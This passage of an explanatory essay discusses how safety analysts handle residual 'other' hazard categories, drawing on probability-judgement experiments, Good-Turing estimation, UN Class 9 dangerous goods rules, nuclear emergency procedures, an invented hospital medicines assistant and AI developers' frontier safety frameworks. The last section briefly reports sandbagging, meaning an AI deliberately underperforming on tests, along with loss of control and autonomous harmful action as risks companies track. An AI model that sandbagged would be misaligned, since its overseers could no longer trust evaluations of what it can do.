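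Forgetting can't explain the 164%, since nobody forgets that a man may live for five more years. Mentioning an outcome made it seem more likely. This complicates the obvious advice to list the hazards in "other" before estimating its risk. Listing them reminds analysts of hazards they had overlooked, but the added attention to those hazards may push the estimate too high. In the heart-attack case, every group gave estimates higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

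The wording also changed what the students would do. In one case, a woman with a long history of lupus, an immune system disease, had a fever and a headache. When the description listed five possible diagnoses, 32% of the students would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis.

### Disputes about the explanation

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest an explanation for the car experiment that doesn't rely on memory. They propose that people start by giving each listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, which would explain why "other" rose when branches were removed, but by far too little. They found the effect in five studies. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also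 showed it. They conclude that availability, ambiguity and guesses about what the experimenter wanted can't fully account for it.

If people underestimate "other" because they forget what it contains, naming three of its members improves the estimate. If they start by giving every row an equal share of the risk, naming three members raises the estimate because it adds three rows, and three trivial rows would raise it too. An analyst could then get almost any figure by choosing how to divide the list into rows.

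The equal-shares effect has been replicated, though in a weaker form. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four earlier studies by Fox and Rottenstreich with 603 American participants. One version of a question was about the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other version was about the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. The wording mattered in most cases, but it had no consistent effect when people chose between two options instead of stating a probability. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, a published assessment of the replication, Espinosa (2025) reports that seven of the eleven effects were in the same direction as the originals but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from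 zero. The replication did not test the fault tree.

Some evidence also contradicts support theory. Wisniewski and co-authors found in experiments that naming parts of a category did not reliably raise its judged probability, and that naming untypical parts lowered it. They suggest that people interpret a category through its typical members, so an untypical example narrows their attention to a small part of it. A team that illustrates "other" with its most bizarre ideas could therefore estimate a lower probability than if it had given no examples.

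Searching harder for causes can also lower the estimate for "other". *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who had to think of more causes of failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to think of fewer. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and they apparently took this as a sign that few were left. This happened mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more judged by the causes they had thought of, and they still underestimated "other", but by less.

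### What an expert's figure is worth

None of these disputes makes the expert's low figure good evidence that "other" holds little risk. In the car experiment, students gave "other" 8% when it should have had 8%, and 14% when it should have had 47%. An analyst who reports that unlisted hazards make up a tenth of the risk might be right, but could easily have reported the same figure if the list were missing half of the risk.

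Experience gives analysts limited help in judging how much risk "other" holds. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, says people need many similar cases, feedback on how each turned out, and relevant information to develop good intuitive judgement. Analysts who judge hazard lists seldom get that feedback, because they learn that a list was incomplete only when something goes wrong, which may take years or never happen. Strigini, who says he drew on the more pessimistic research, adds that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who doubts that a system will be reliable enough than one who predicts very high reliability, since the doubter has probably seen failures of that kind. Similarly, it should be more reasonable to trust an analyst who says "other" is large than one who says it is small, since the analyst who says it is large probably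 has something in mind, and the team can ask what.

A cautious range does not solve the problem, because people often make the range too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people gave limits they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value fell outside those limits 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%.

Naming hazards is still worthwhile, because a named hazard can get a requirement even if the estimate stays poor. Prompts help, such as the list by Slovic and colleagues of some ways experts overlook routes to disaster. Each item suggests a candidate hazard for the invented medicines assistant.

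| What experts overlooked | Case | Candidate for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People's mistakes | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | A pharmacist reads the model's summary and skips the patient's own message |
| How the parts work together | Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | The record system goes down and the assistant answers from last month's prescriptions |
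| Slow, cumulative effects | Scientists were slow to discover the damage that acid rain from coal does to ecosystems | Patients gradually stop reporting side effects to anyone |
| Reactions to a safety measure | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose | Doctors explain less because the assistant will do it |
| One cause that defeats several safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | The model and the program that checks doses both rely on the same wrong body weight |

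After this exercise, the team can ask for estimates in two ways. One analyst divides the risk between "on the list" and "not on the list", where an equal share is 50%. Another divides it among the eight hazards and "other", where an equal share is 11%. If their figures for "other" are close, the layout probably did not produce them. The team should also ask about counts, such as how many of the next 100 harmful answers would be of an unlisted kind, because Tversky and Koehler found less distortion in judgements of frequency than of probability. The gain may be small, since the car experiment already used counts out of 100.

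The hospital could also repeat the car experiment on its own experts. It would hide three hazards whose frequency it knows from its records, show a pharmacist the other five, and compare her figure for "other" with the hidden hazards' recorded share. If she gives 15% and the records show 45%, she has underestimated by a factor of three. The team can't simply triple her next answer, though, because the hidden hazards were ones people know about, and a real "other" category can include hazards nobody has identified.

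### Counting the kinds seen once

Once a system is in use, the team can estimate the risk in "other" without having to imagine the hazards it contains. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in *The population frequencies of species and the estimation of population parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Biologists collecting specimens can use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet caught.

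By the *Good-Turing estimate*, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events so far)

Suppose the hospital has logged 500 incidents, sorted them by kind, and found 15 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a kind not yet in the log is about 15/500, or 3%.

We can see why by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its kind would have been new to the other 499. This is true of 15 of the 500 incidents, because nothing else in the log was of the same kind.

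The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all incidents, the chance that it occurs exactly once among N incidents is N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The factor (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability that kind i has not occurred in the first N − 1 incidents, and pᵢ is the probability that it occurs next. The sum is therefore the probability that incident N is of a new kind. The sum includes kinds that nobody has seen, but the team does not need to know what they are or how many there are.

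The 3% estimate is approximate, because the number of kinds seen once could easily have been four higher or lower by chance, which would make it about 2% or 4%. The team can check the estimate against the next 500 incidents, which should include at most about 15 new kinds, and probably fewer, since each discovery leaves less to find. Finding 40 would mean that something had changed since the estimate was made.

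To compare the result with the limit for "other", the team has to convert it from a share of incidents into a share of answers. If the 500 incidents came from 10 million answers, incidents occur in 5 answers per 100,000, and 3% of that is 0.15 per 100,000, well below the limit of 2. This estimate may be too high, because some of the kinds that have not yet occurred, possibly including M8 (giving a method of self-harm), are already on the hazard list rather than in "other".

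But the log contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. If staff and patients notice only one in twenty harms of an unfamiliar kind, the true rate is 3 per 100,000, which exceeds the limit. The calculation can't show this, and people are probably least likely to notice harms that nobody expects.

The estimate also depends on how the team sorts incidents into kinds. If each of the 500 incidents has its own heading, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%, but if the team files them all under "wrong advice", the estimate is zero. The team should settle the headings before it counts. It can use the same rule as for splitting hazards, and treat two incidents as the same kind if they call for the same requirement, safeguard, evidence and severity rating.

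Repeated incidents with a single cause can also distort the estimate. Suppose a faulty update to the medicines database caused 40 of the 500 incidents in one afternoon, and that kind of incident never occurred at any other time. The 40 should count as one event, which leaves 461 events and 16 kinds seen once, or 3.5%. The difference here is small, but it could be large in a log dominated by a few such bursts.

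Even a well-kept log supports the estimate only under certain conditions:

- The future has to resemble the log. As with a clean test run, a change to the model, the patients or the medicines makes the old figure unreliable.
- The estimate counts incidents and ignores how bad they are. The 3% might consist of misleading advice about vitamins, or it might include the first death. Severe kinds are often rare, so they are more likely than mild ones to be missing from the log.
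- Nobody may be choosing the incidents on purpose. Attackers do, so the estimate fails against them as the rule of three does.

### Unknown scenarios on the road

Developers of automated driving face the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can list every situation that occurs on a road. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle causes while all its parts are working as designed. For example, a camera with no fault may still fail to distinguish a pale trailer from a bright sky.

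The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They analyse the known ones, change the design and test the result. They look for unknown ones by driving and simulating under varied conditions, and any they find are then treated as known. Manufacturers have to set a target for this search and keep monitoring vehicles after they go on sale.

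Here only the scenario is unknown, which is a narrower gap than an unlisted hazard. "The vehicle is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance" is a named hazard, and a pale trailer against a bright sky is one of countless ways it can arise. The developer can write a requirement for that hazard and record every breach of it on the road without having thought of pale trailers. Listing a broad condition as a hazard moves much of the uncertainty out of "other" and into a listed hazard, where it can be measured.

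Under UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products (third edition, 2023), developers attach measurements with thresholds, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in their safety case. If vehicles cross a threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer has to find out why and correct the case. An incident that the hazard analysis did not foresee is therefore evidence against the analysis as well as a fault to fix.

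How much risk remains after engineers fix the hazards they have seen depends on whether the same causes keep recurring. Two hypothetical fleets have each driven 10 million miles and had ten hazardous surprises. In the first fleet, the surprises come from five causes, each of which occurs about once in 5 million miles. The fleet has probably encountered most of them, so its engineers can remove about 86% of the risk by fixing the causes they have seen. The second fleet is exposed to 1,000 causes, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. Its ten surprises almost certainly had ten different causes, and fixing all of them removes about 1% of the risk.

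Both fleets have the same rate of surprises, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. In the fleet with five causes, typically only one or two of the ten surprises would have a cause that appears just once, which gives an estimate of about 14%. In the fleet with 1,000 causes, the estimate is close to 100%. That fleet's developer can't make the vehicles safe by repairing one cause after another, so it has to restrict where they drive or give them a response that works without knowing the cause, such as slowing down whenever the sensors disagree.

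## Keeping an "other" category useful: Class 9 dangerous goods

Developers who can't empty their "other" category have to manage it for as long as the system is in use. Transport regulators have managed one for decades. The UN's rules for moving dangerous goods sort them into nine classes, including explosives, gases and flammable liquids, and Class 9 covers goods that fit none of the other eight.

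The UN Sub-Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods, a group of government experts, drafts these rules as a model for national, air and sea regulators. ICAO's *Class 9* (2013), a paper for the aviation agency's dangerous goods panel, quotes the Sub-Committee's objective of "dividing all current and future dangerous goods into these classes". The Sub-Committee can't guarantee this for future goods without a residual category.

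The experts also designed the classes around the containers the goods need, their physical and chemical properties, and the best response if they escape. Goods in one class should therefore need roughly the same packaging and emergency response, but those in Class 9 do not. This standard is close to the stopping rule for dividing hazards.

### One label for 59 entries

In 2013, ICAO counted 59 entries in Class 9, divided into ten groupings. The last column of the table gives the sub-labels that the United Kingdom's expert proposed a year later, in a document reproduced in ICAO's *UN Sub-Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods Working Papers* (2014).

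| Grouping | Entries in 2013 | Proposed sub-label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine dust that endangers health | 2 | 9A |
| Substances that give off flammable vapour | 2 | 9B |
| Lithium batteries | 6 | 9C |
| Capacitors | 2 | 9D |
| Life-saving appliances | 3 | 9E |
| Goods that may form dioxins in a fire | 6 | 9F |
| Goods carried at high temperature | 2 | 9G |
| Environmentally hazardous substances | 2 | 9H |
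| Genetically modified organisms | 2 | 9I |
| Other dangerous goods that meet no other class's definition | 32 | None |

More than half of the entries were in the last grouping, a catch-all within Class 9, which is itself a catch-all. It included dry ice and benzaldehyde, an almond-scented liquid. Packages from all ten groupings carried the same label, a white diamond with seven black stripes and a figure 9, which doesn't indicate what the danger is.

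Class 9 is more useful than its label suggests, because every entry also has a four-digit UN number that determines the detailed transport rules. Dry ice is UN 1845, and lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own are UN 3480. Anyone with the number and the right list can look up how to pack the goods or fight a fire. The vague label is a problem for people who don't or can't read the number, such as a loader in a hurry or a fire crew too far away.

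### Why lithium batteries exposed the problem

A damaged or short-circuited lithium cell can go into *thermal runaway*, in which reactions inside the cell release heat that speeds up the reactions. The cell may become hot enough to set off the one next to it. ICAO told the Sub-Committee in 2013 that halon, the gas in aircraft fire suppression systems, cannot extinguish a lithium metal battery fire. With lithium-ion batteries, halon controls the open flames and keeps the fire from spreading to nearby materials, but it does not stop thermal runaway from spreading through the shipment.

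Dry ice is frozen carbon dioxide. It doesn't burn, but it turns into gas that can suffocate people in a closed space or burst a sealed container. A firefighter who knows only that a box is in Class 9 can't tell whether to expect a fire that may reignite or a lack of oxygen.

Before 1989, regulators would have classified lithium batteries by the lithium they contain, as substances that give off flammable gas in contact with water, at the highest of three danger levels. The edition of the UN rules published that year moved them to Class 9. The old class described a sealed battery poorly because it covered only the reaction with water, but Class 9 did not describe the hazard at all.

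The Sub-Committee discussed energy storage again in 2009. An analysis distinguished chemical hazards, electrical hazards and a combination of both. The Sub-Committee noted an opinion that these products did not need a special section in the rules, and a recommendation to leave the existing rules unchanged. ICAO later objected that this overlooked one of the analysis's conclusions, that charged batteries may present both kinds of hazard if they short-circuit in transit.

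### A slow repair

When ICAO raised the matter in June 2013, most delegations agreed that the Class 9 label alone could not adequately communicate such different hazards, but they did not agree on a remedy. Suggestions included divisions within Class 9 and a new Class 10 for everything that stores energy, from capacitors to vehicles. The Sub-Committee asked the experts to find a solution that would not leave air, sea and land transport with separate systems.

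The UK's nine sub-labels, proposed in September 2014, kept the stripes and added a picture below them, such as a thermometer for hot cargo or a DNA helix for modified organisms. It is much harder to design a picture for the entries in the inner "other" grouping, which have no shared name. The UK's expert wrote that these entries needed further consideration but were beyond the paper's scope. If regulators had accepted the whole proposal, 32 of the 59 entries would still have had the plain label.

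Regulators adopted only the battery label, in December 2014. The label, numbered 9A, shows a row of batteries, one of them broken and on fire. A working group had recommended showing only the main hazard, flammability, although ICAO had complained about the electrical hazard as well. Air and sea rules allowed the new label from January 2017 and required it from January 2019, thirty years after batteries entered Class 9.

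The label still did not distinguish a battery likely to burn from one that would only get warm. By mid-2016, ICAO had banned lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own from the holds of passenger aircraft and limited their charge to 30% on cargo aircraft. According to ICAO's *Update on the Development of a Hazard-Based Classification System for Lithium Batteries* (2024), one reason was that airlines could not find out the specific hazards of each type of battery. Without that information, ICAO had to apply the same restrictions to the mildest batteries as to the most dangerous.

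In mid-2026 the United States proposed splitting Class 9 into four divisions: environmentally hazardous substances (9.1); energy storage (9.2); low-hazard energetic goods, which contain small amounts of explosive-like material (9.3); and everything else (9.4). The proposal had support in principle, but delegates still disagreed on important parts, according to two accounts of the session. *Rapport från det 68:e mötet med FN:s subkommitté TDG* (2026) is by Myndigheten för civilt försvar, Sweden's civil defence agency, which took part. Americase International wrote its *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026) for companies that ship batteries.

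Experts agreed most strongly on a division for batteries. Americase International reports concern that adding the dead fish and tree symbol for environmentally hazardous substances to a Class 9 label would cause confusion, because goods in other classes sometimes carry the same symbol as a separate mark. Some experts therefore wanted to leave these substances in the residual division, 9.4, which would make it larger. According to Myndigheten för civilt försvar, the ammunition makers' association SAAMI argued that Class 9 should be only for very low hazards and that including batteries could undermine the system.

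Americase International reports that the last division, 9.4, "did not produce significant discussion". The United States said it would submit a revised proposal to the Sub-Committee's next session, from 23 November to 1 December 2026. As of early October, Class 9 therefore remains undivided except for its battery label.

### An entry rule and an owner

A residual category needs a rule for what may enter it. Goods belong in the inner "other" grouping in Class 9 if they present a danger during transport and do not meet the definition of another class. The first condition is circular, like the hazard "unsafe flight". In practice, the Sub-Committee gives it a meaning by deciding which goods to list. The second condition is easier to check and does most to limit what enters the grouping, because it makes people try the named categories before they use "other".

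The rule has to apply to existing entries as well as new ones. IHMM, which certifies people who handle hazardous materials, summarised a debate about substances that are in Class 9 because they give off flammable vapour but may also meet the criteria for flammable solids in Class 4. China asked for a clarification, with support from the United States, but withdrew the proposal after Belgium objected that it could reopen the classification of everything in Class 9. Belgium's concern was reasonable, since shippers need stable rules, but it suggests that some entries might not meet the class's own criteria.

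Someone must also be responsible for the category and have the authority to change it. For Class 9 that is the Sub-Committee, which meets four times in every two-year cycle and can consider newly discovered dangers. But it needs broad agreement among governments with different interests, and 13 years after most of them agreed that the label was inadequate, they had fixed it only for batteries. ICAO could act faster on aircraft because it needed agreement only on air transport.

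The body responsible for a category can also send a problem back and forth between its own groups. In 2026 the Sub-Committee asked its working group on explosives to consider criteria for the proposed division 9.3, but Americase International reports that the group could not make progress on the technical questions without more guidance from the Sub-Committee.

### A default action

People will encounter hazards in an "other" category before anyone has identified them, so they need safe interim instructions. Transport authorities in the United States, Canada and Mexico publish the *Emergency Response Guidebook* for the first firefighters and police officers to reach an accident. Responders normally use the UN number or placard to find the matching guide. If they can't identify the cargo but believe it is hazardous, they use Guide 111, which covers mixed loads and unidentified cargo, until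 they learn more.

Under Guide 111, responders assume the cargo might explode, burn, poison people or react with water. They keep everyone at least 100 metres away in all directions, or 800 metres if a tank is on fire. Distance helps against nearly all of these dangers, so responders don't have to know which one they face. Closing a road for a lorry full of dry ice is expensive but does little harm, and responders can reopen it as soon as somebody finds the shipping papers.

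Nuclear operators learned to work in a similar way after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Because of an instrument reading, the operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Most emergency procedures at the time were written for particular events, such as a broken pipe, so operators had to identify the event to choose the right procedure. The crew at Three Mile Island had misidentified the event.

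The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards required operators to rewrite their procedures. Its *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1982) called for procedures that let operators keep a plant safe without first diagnosing what had happened. At plants designed by Westinghouse, operators check six safety functions in order of priority:

1. The nuclear chain reaction has stopped.
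2. Water is cooling the core.
3. Something is carrying the heat away from the reactor's cooling system.
4. The reactor vessel is not at risk of cracking.
5. The containment building is intact.
6. The cooling system holds the right amount of water.

If the core is too hot, the operators restore cooling, whether the cause is a broken pipe, a stuck valve or a fault no engineer anticipated. These plants also kept their event-based procedures, because a crew that has correctly identified a fault can usually deal with it more efficiently with them. Operators switch to the general procedures if a safety function is in danger, including when they have misdiagnosed the fault.

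This works because the list of functions is short and physics limits what can go wrong with them. Overheating may have countless causes, but a reactor that has stopped its chain reaction, keeps its fuel cool and contains its radioactive material is safe. But the procedures depend on reliable instruments. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the tsunami cut power to the instruments in several control rooms, so operators often could not see which functions they had lost.

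A default can also be a classification. The draft battery rules that ICAO circulated in 2024 sort batteries by how they behave when testers deliberately make a cell overheat:

| Division | Does thermal runaway spread? | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 94A | Yes | Fire |
| 94B | Yes | No fire, but the gas could explode |
| 94C | Yes | No fire or explosive gas |
| 94D | No | Fire |
| 94E | No | No fire, but a hazardous volume of gas and high temperature |
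| 94F | No | No fire, but a hazardous volume of gas |
| 94G | No | No fire, but high temperature |
| 94H | No | None of these |
| 94X | Not tested | Unknown |

The first eight divisions cover every combination of answers that the draft distinguishes. Untested batteries go into 94X, along with prototypes, small production runs and damaged or defective batteries. The working group behind the draft treats 94X as the most severe division. A manufacturer can get a battery out of 94X by testing it, and has a reason to do so if the milder divisions have lighter rules. An "other" category with lenient rules would give manufacturers a reason not to test.

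Americase International reports that by 2026 the working group had reduced its scheme to five categories, A to E, and planned a comprehensive proposal for the November session. The old and new systems would run side by side for years, perhaps until 2032 or later.

A strict default for unknown cases may well be right for damaged batteries, but it would place the heaviest restrictions on developers of promising new batteries when they have the least test data. A default also has to be safe for every member of the category, which is the same condition that allows a catch-all to support part of a safety argument. For example, responders who poured water on every unidentified cargo would make some fires worse.

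### When to split something off, and what to write down

The list's owner needs a signal that something in "other" deserves its own category. Aviation investigators use a shared list of occurrence categories from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US-based group of airlines, manufacturers and authorities. It has an "Other" category for occurrences that no other category covers, and a separate "Unknown or undetermined" category for those with too little information to classify.

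Because investigators file incomplete cases elsewhere, a growing "Other" means that aircraft are having accidents or incidents the list doesn't describe, not that investigators are behind with their paperwork. Somebody still has to read the cases to see whether they resemble each other. Later editions of the list added categories for medical problems and navigation errors.

Counting entries would not have been enough to show when Class 9 needed a review. The 32 entries in its inner "other" grouping were a reason for one, but batteries were outside that grouping and had only six entries. Their danger grew because manufacturers shipped far more of them, and a single entry can cover millions of packages. The trigger for a review should therefore also depend on how often people encounter a hazard and how badly it can go wrong. One death should be enough, even if the number of entries hasn't changed.

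When the owner of a catch-all category splits something off, a new category based on a condition will usually last longer than one based on a product. In 2026, Italy asked the Sub-Committee for a rule on pressure sensors containing a small amount of a water-reactive metal alloy, and the car industry wanted something similar for sealed engine parts. The delegates instead adopted one provision for sealed articles in general, with limits on the amount of reactive metal and requirements for robust design. According to Americase International, the provision can also cover future products without a new entry for each.

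Finally, the owner has to keep a record of what entered the category, what left it, and why. In its 2013 paper, 24 years after batteries had moved to Class 9, ICAO had to ask other experts why some articles had been put there. If the reasons had been easy to find, the experts could have checked whether they still held. A record also keeps old figures comparable. The 2024 draft kept the existing UN numbers for untested batteries and gave new numbers to tested ones, so a shipping document with an old number would still have a clear meaning.

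### An "other" entry for the medicines assistant

The team at the invented hospital can now write an "other" entry, listed after the named hazards, that tells staff what to do.

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Entry rule | An incident goes here if it led to an injury or a disclosure of private data, or could have done so in the worst case, and two people have checked it against every named hazard without finding a match. Incidents with too little information go on a separate list for at most five days. |
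| Owner | The chief pharmacist. The pharmacist on duty can suspend the assistant at any hour without asking for permission. |
| Default action | The assistant stops answering that patient and shows a fixed message with the pharmacy's number and the emergency number. A pharmacist phones the patient the same day. |
| Trigger | The owner reviews the entry after any injury or disclosure, after a second incident of the same kind, and every three months in any case. |
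| Record | For each incident: the conversation, the date, who classified it, and the named hazard it later moved to, with the reason. |

Staff must not wait for the entry rule before starting the default action, because two people may need a day to check an incident against every named hazard, and a harmed patient needs help sooner. They start it on simple signs, such as a patient feeling worse after following a reply or a relative reporting that the assistant contradicted a doctor. Like the operators of a nuclear plant, they restore what is needed before looking for the cause, so they first put the patient in touch with a person who can see the whole case and give advice.

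After a false alarm, the patient goes a day without the assistant and the pharmacist has to make a phone call. These burdens are small enough for staff to act on a suspicion, provided the pharmacy has enough people to make the calls, but acting does not undo a disclosure.

Suppose a nurse reports that a patient fell ill after drinking alcohol with an antibiotic. The assistant had put a warning in the last line of its reply, but the patient's old phone cuts off long texts. The dose was right, the medicine suited him and no data leaked, so none of the named hazards fits. The pharmacist on duty suspends the assistant for this patient and phones him. Because the patient was injured, the owner reviews the entry. Because there is only one case and no obvious fix, she leaves it in "other" while an engineer looks into how messages reach older phones.

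Three weeks later, a second patient misses a driving warning in the same way. The team now adds a named hazard, "a patient receives only part of a reply", and requires the service to deliver each reply whole or tell the patient that it is incomplete. A tester can check this on a few old phones. The list had no such safeguard, so the stopping rule supports a separate entry. The owner moves both incidents out of "other" and records the reason. In its next Good-Turing estimate, the team counts them as one kind seen twice, so they no longer add to the estimated chance of meeting something new.

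## Broad categories in AI developers' frameworks and safety cases

The team in the invented medicines assistant example knows what its system is for, so it can tell when an incident fits none of its named hazards. This is harder for developers of general-purpose AI models, because people use the same model to write software, research drugs and answer medical questions. Many of these developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy stating which catastrophic risks the company watches for and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. The frameworks list only a few risks and word them broadly.

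A reader can test a broad category by asking what it includes, what requirement follows from it, and what evidence would show a breach. The reader can also ask where the list as a whole puts a risk that fits none of its categories.

### Four named risks and a search for others

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, which are roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. Every signatory to the chapter has to assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

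Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks in each model. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole, using what they know about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and any warnings from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

The company handles a fifth risk almost the same way as the named four. It writes scenarios of how the risk could cause harm, tests the model, estimates the risk, decides how much is acceptable and reduces whatever exceeds that level. The company must define tiers of model capability for the named four, but it may use another measure for a fifth risk if such tiers don't suit it.

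The five headings are about as vague as "any unsafe output", but this matters little because nobody has to show that "risks to society as a whole" are rare. A company uses the headings to search for candidate risks, and any candidate that counts as systemic becomes an entry with duties attached. The weak point is that the company decides whether a candidate counts as systemic, and it would have to do the extra work if the answer were yes.

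OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the code, lists only the same four risks. OpenAI describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts and government agencies. It does not say which other risks it considered and rejected, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly it searched for them.

OpenAI's four named risk categories are not equally usable. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI has three tiers that describe what a model can do. Its approach to manipulation is "exploratory" and has no tiers, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Loss of control has tiers, but OpenAI calls most of that scheme exploratory too.

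### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's own list

OpenAI also has an older framework that no law requires, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. The last column of the table is an inference from those criteria.

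| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | What this keeps off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Dangers nobody has imagined |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the danger | Dangers that appear only in use |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An accident that kills 200 people |
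| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Harms that were already as easy to cause |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can prevent it from following | Slow harms that society could still correct |

The first two criteria exclude unknown risks, because nobody can trace the causes of a harm they haven't thought of, or build a test for it. This is reasonable for a list whose entries trigger expensive safeguards, but developers then need another way to handle unknown risks.

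OpenAI used the criteria to drop persuasion, which it had previously tracked. It argues that many persuasion risks need solutions across society, and it now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It cites its definition of severe harm but doesn't show why persuasion falls short of it. Harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, is on OpenAI's other list because the EU code names it, but OpenAI sets no threshold for either risk.

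OpenAI puts five more capabilities in a second group, Research Categories, for risks that it can't yet measure well or that matter mainly because they could undermine other safeguards. They include long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI attaches a possible response to each. If a model may be sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI can assume a cautious upper limit for its real ability. This works like the default action for an unidentified cargo.

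All five are risks that somebody had already named. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, also had a workstream for finding new categories of risk, which OpenAI called "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version no longer mentions them explicitly. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI now waits until an unknown risk becomes known before revising the framework, although the old category was meant to prepare for such risks before anyone could identify them. OpenAI still promises to review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant, but a review depends on somebody having noticed a new risk, which the old workstream assigned people to look for.

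### What other companies leave out

OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria, though Meta's require a "catastrophic" outcome where OpenAI's require a severe one. Meta also works in an order closer to STPA. It starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, maps how they could come about, and describes scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a company's well-protected network from start to finish without help. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), only Meta and xAI publish such concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

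Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Nine of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those over others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, scored above 10% for justifying what they excluded.

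Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four kinds of risk that the raters suggested: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. But it scored no higher than 10% for justifying its exclusions, so a company can cover a wide range of risks without adequately explaining why it left others out.

Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on how likely they are to be methodologically immature. OpenAI has similar doubts about self-replication but keeps it as a Research Category, along with nuclear risks. When research on a risk is immature, studying it further seems more reasonable than dropping it.

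All twelve companies scored 10% or less on processes for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None commits to searching for risk categories it doesn't already have.

These scores cover only what companies have promised to do, and a company may search for new risks without having promised to. The raters left out practices that appear only in research papers, such as the open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in 2022. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework.

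Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Version 2.2 listed capabilities, such as cyber operations, that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. Like OpenAI's Research Categories, the list covered risks that Anthropic knew about but could not yet define precisely.

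### Capabilities in place of hazards

Most entries in these frameworks are capabilities, meaning things a model could do for a user or on its own. OpenAI focuses on capabilities because it believes only a limited number of them could create new risks of severe harm, and because it can test for them before release. Some of the harms have never happened, so developers have no accident records for them. Developers also can't list every use of a general-purpose model, but they can examine its capabilities.

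A capability is seldom a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense. Like "aircraft in flight", many dangerous abilities of AI models are part of what the system is for. OpenAI notes that the skills behind cyberattacks also help defenders. The invented hospital needs a model that knows which doses are lethal, because otherwise the model couldn't warn anyone about them. The hospital's hazard M8 is that the assistant gives a patient a method of self-harm. With a threshold at "knows lethal doses", the hospital would know when it needs safeguards for M8, but an engineer would still have to work out what those safeguards should prevent.

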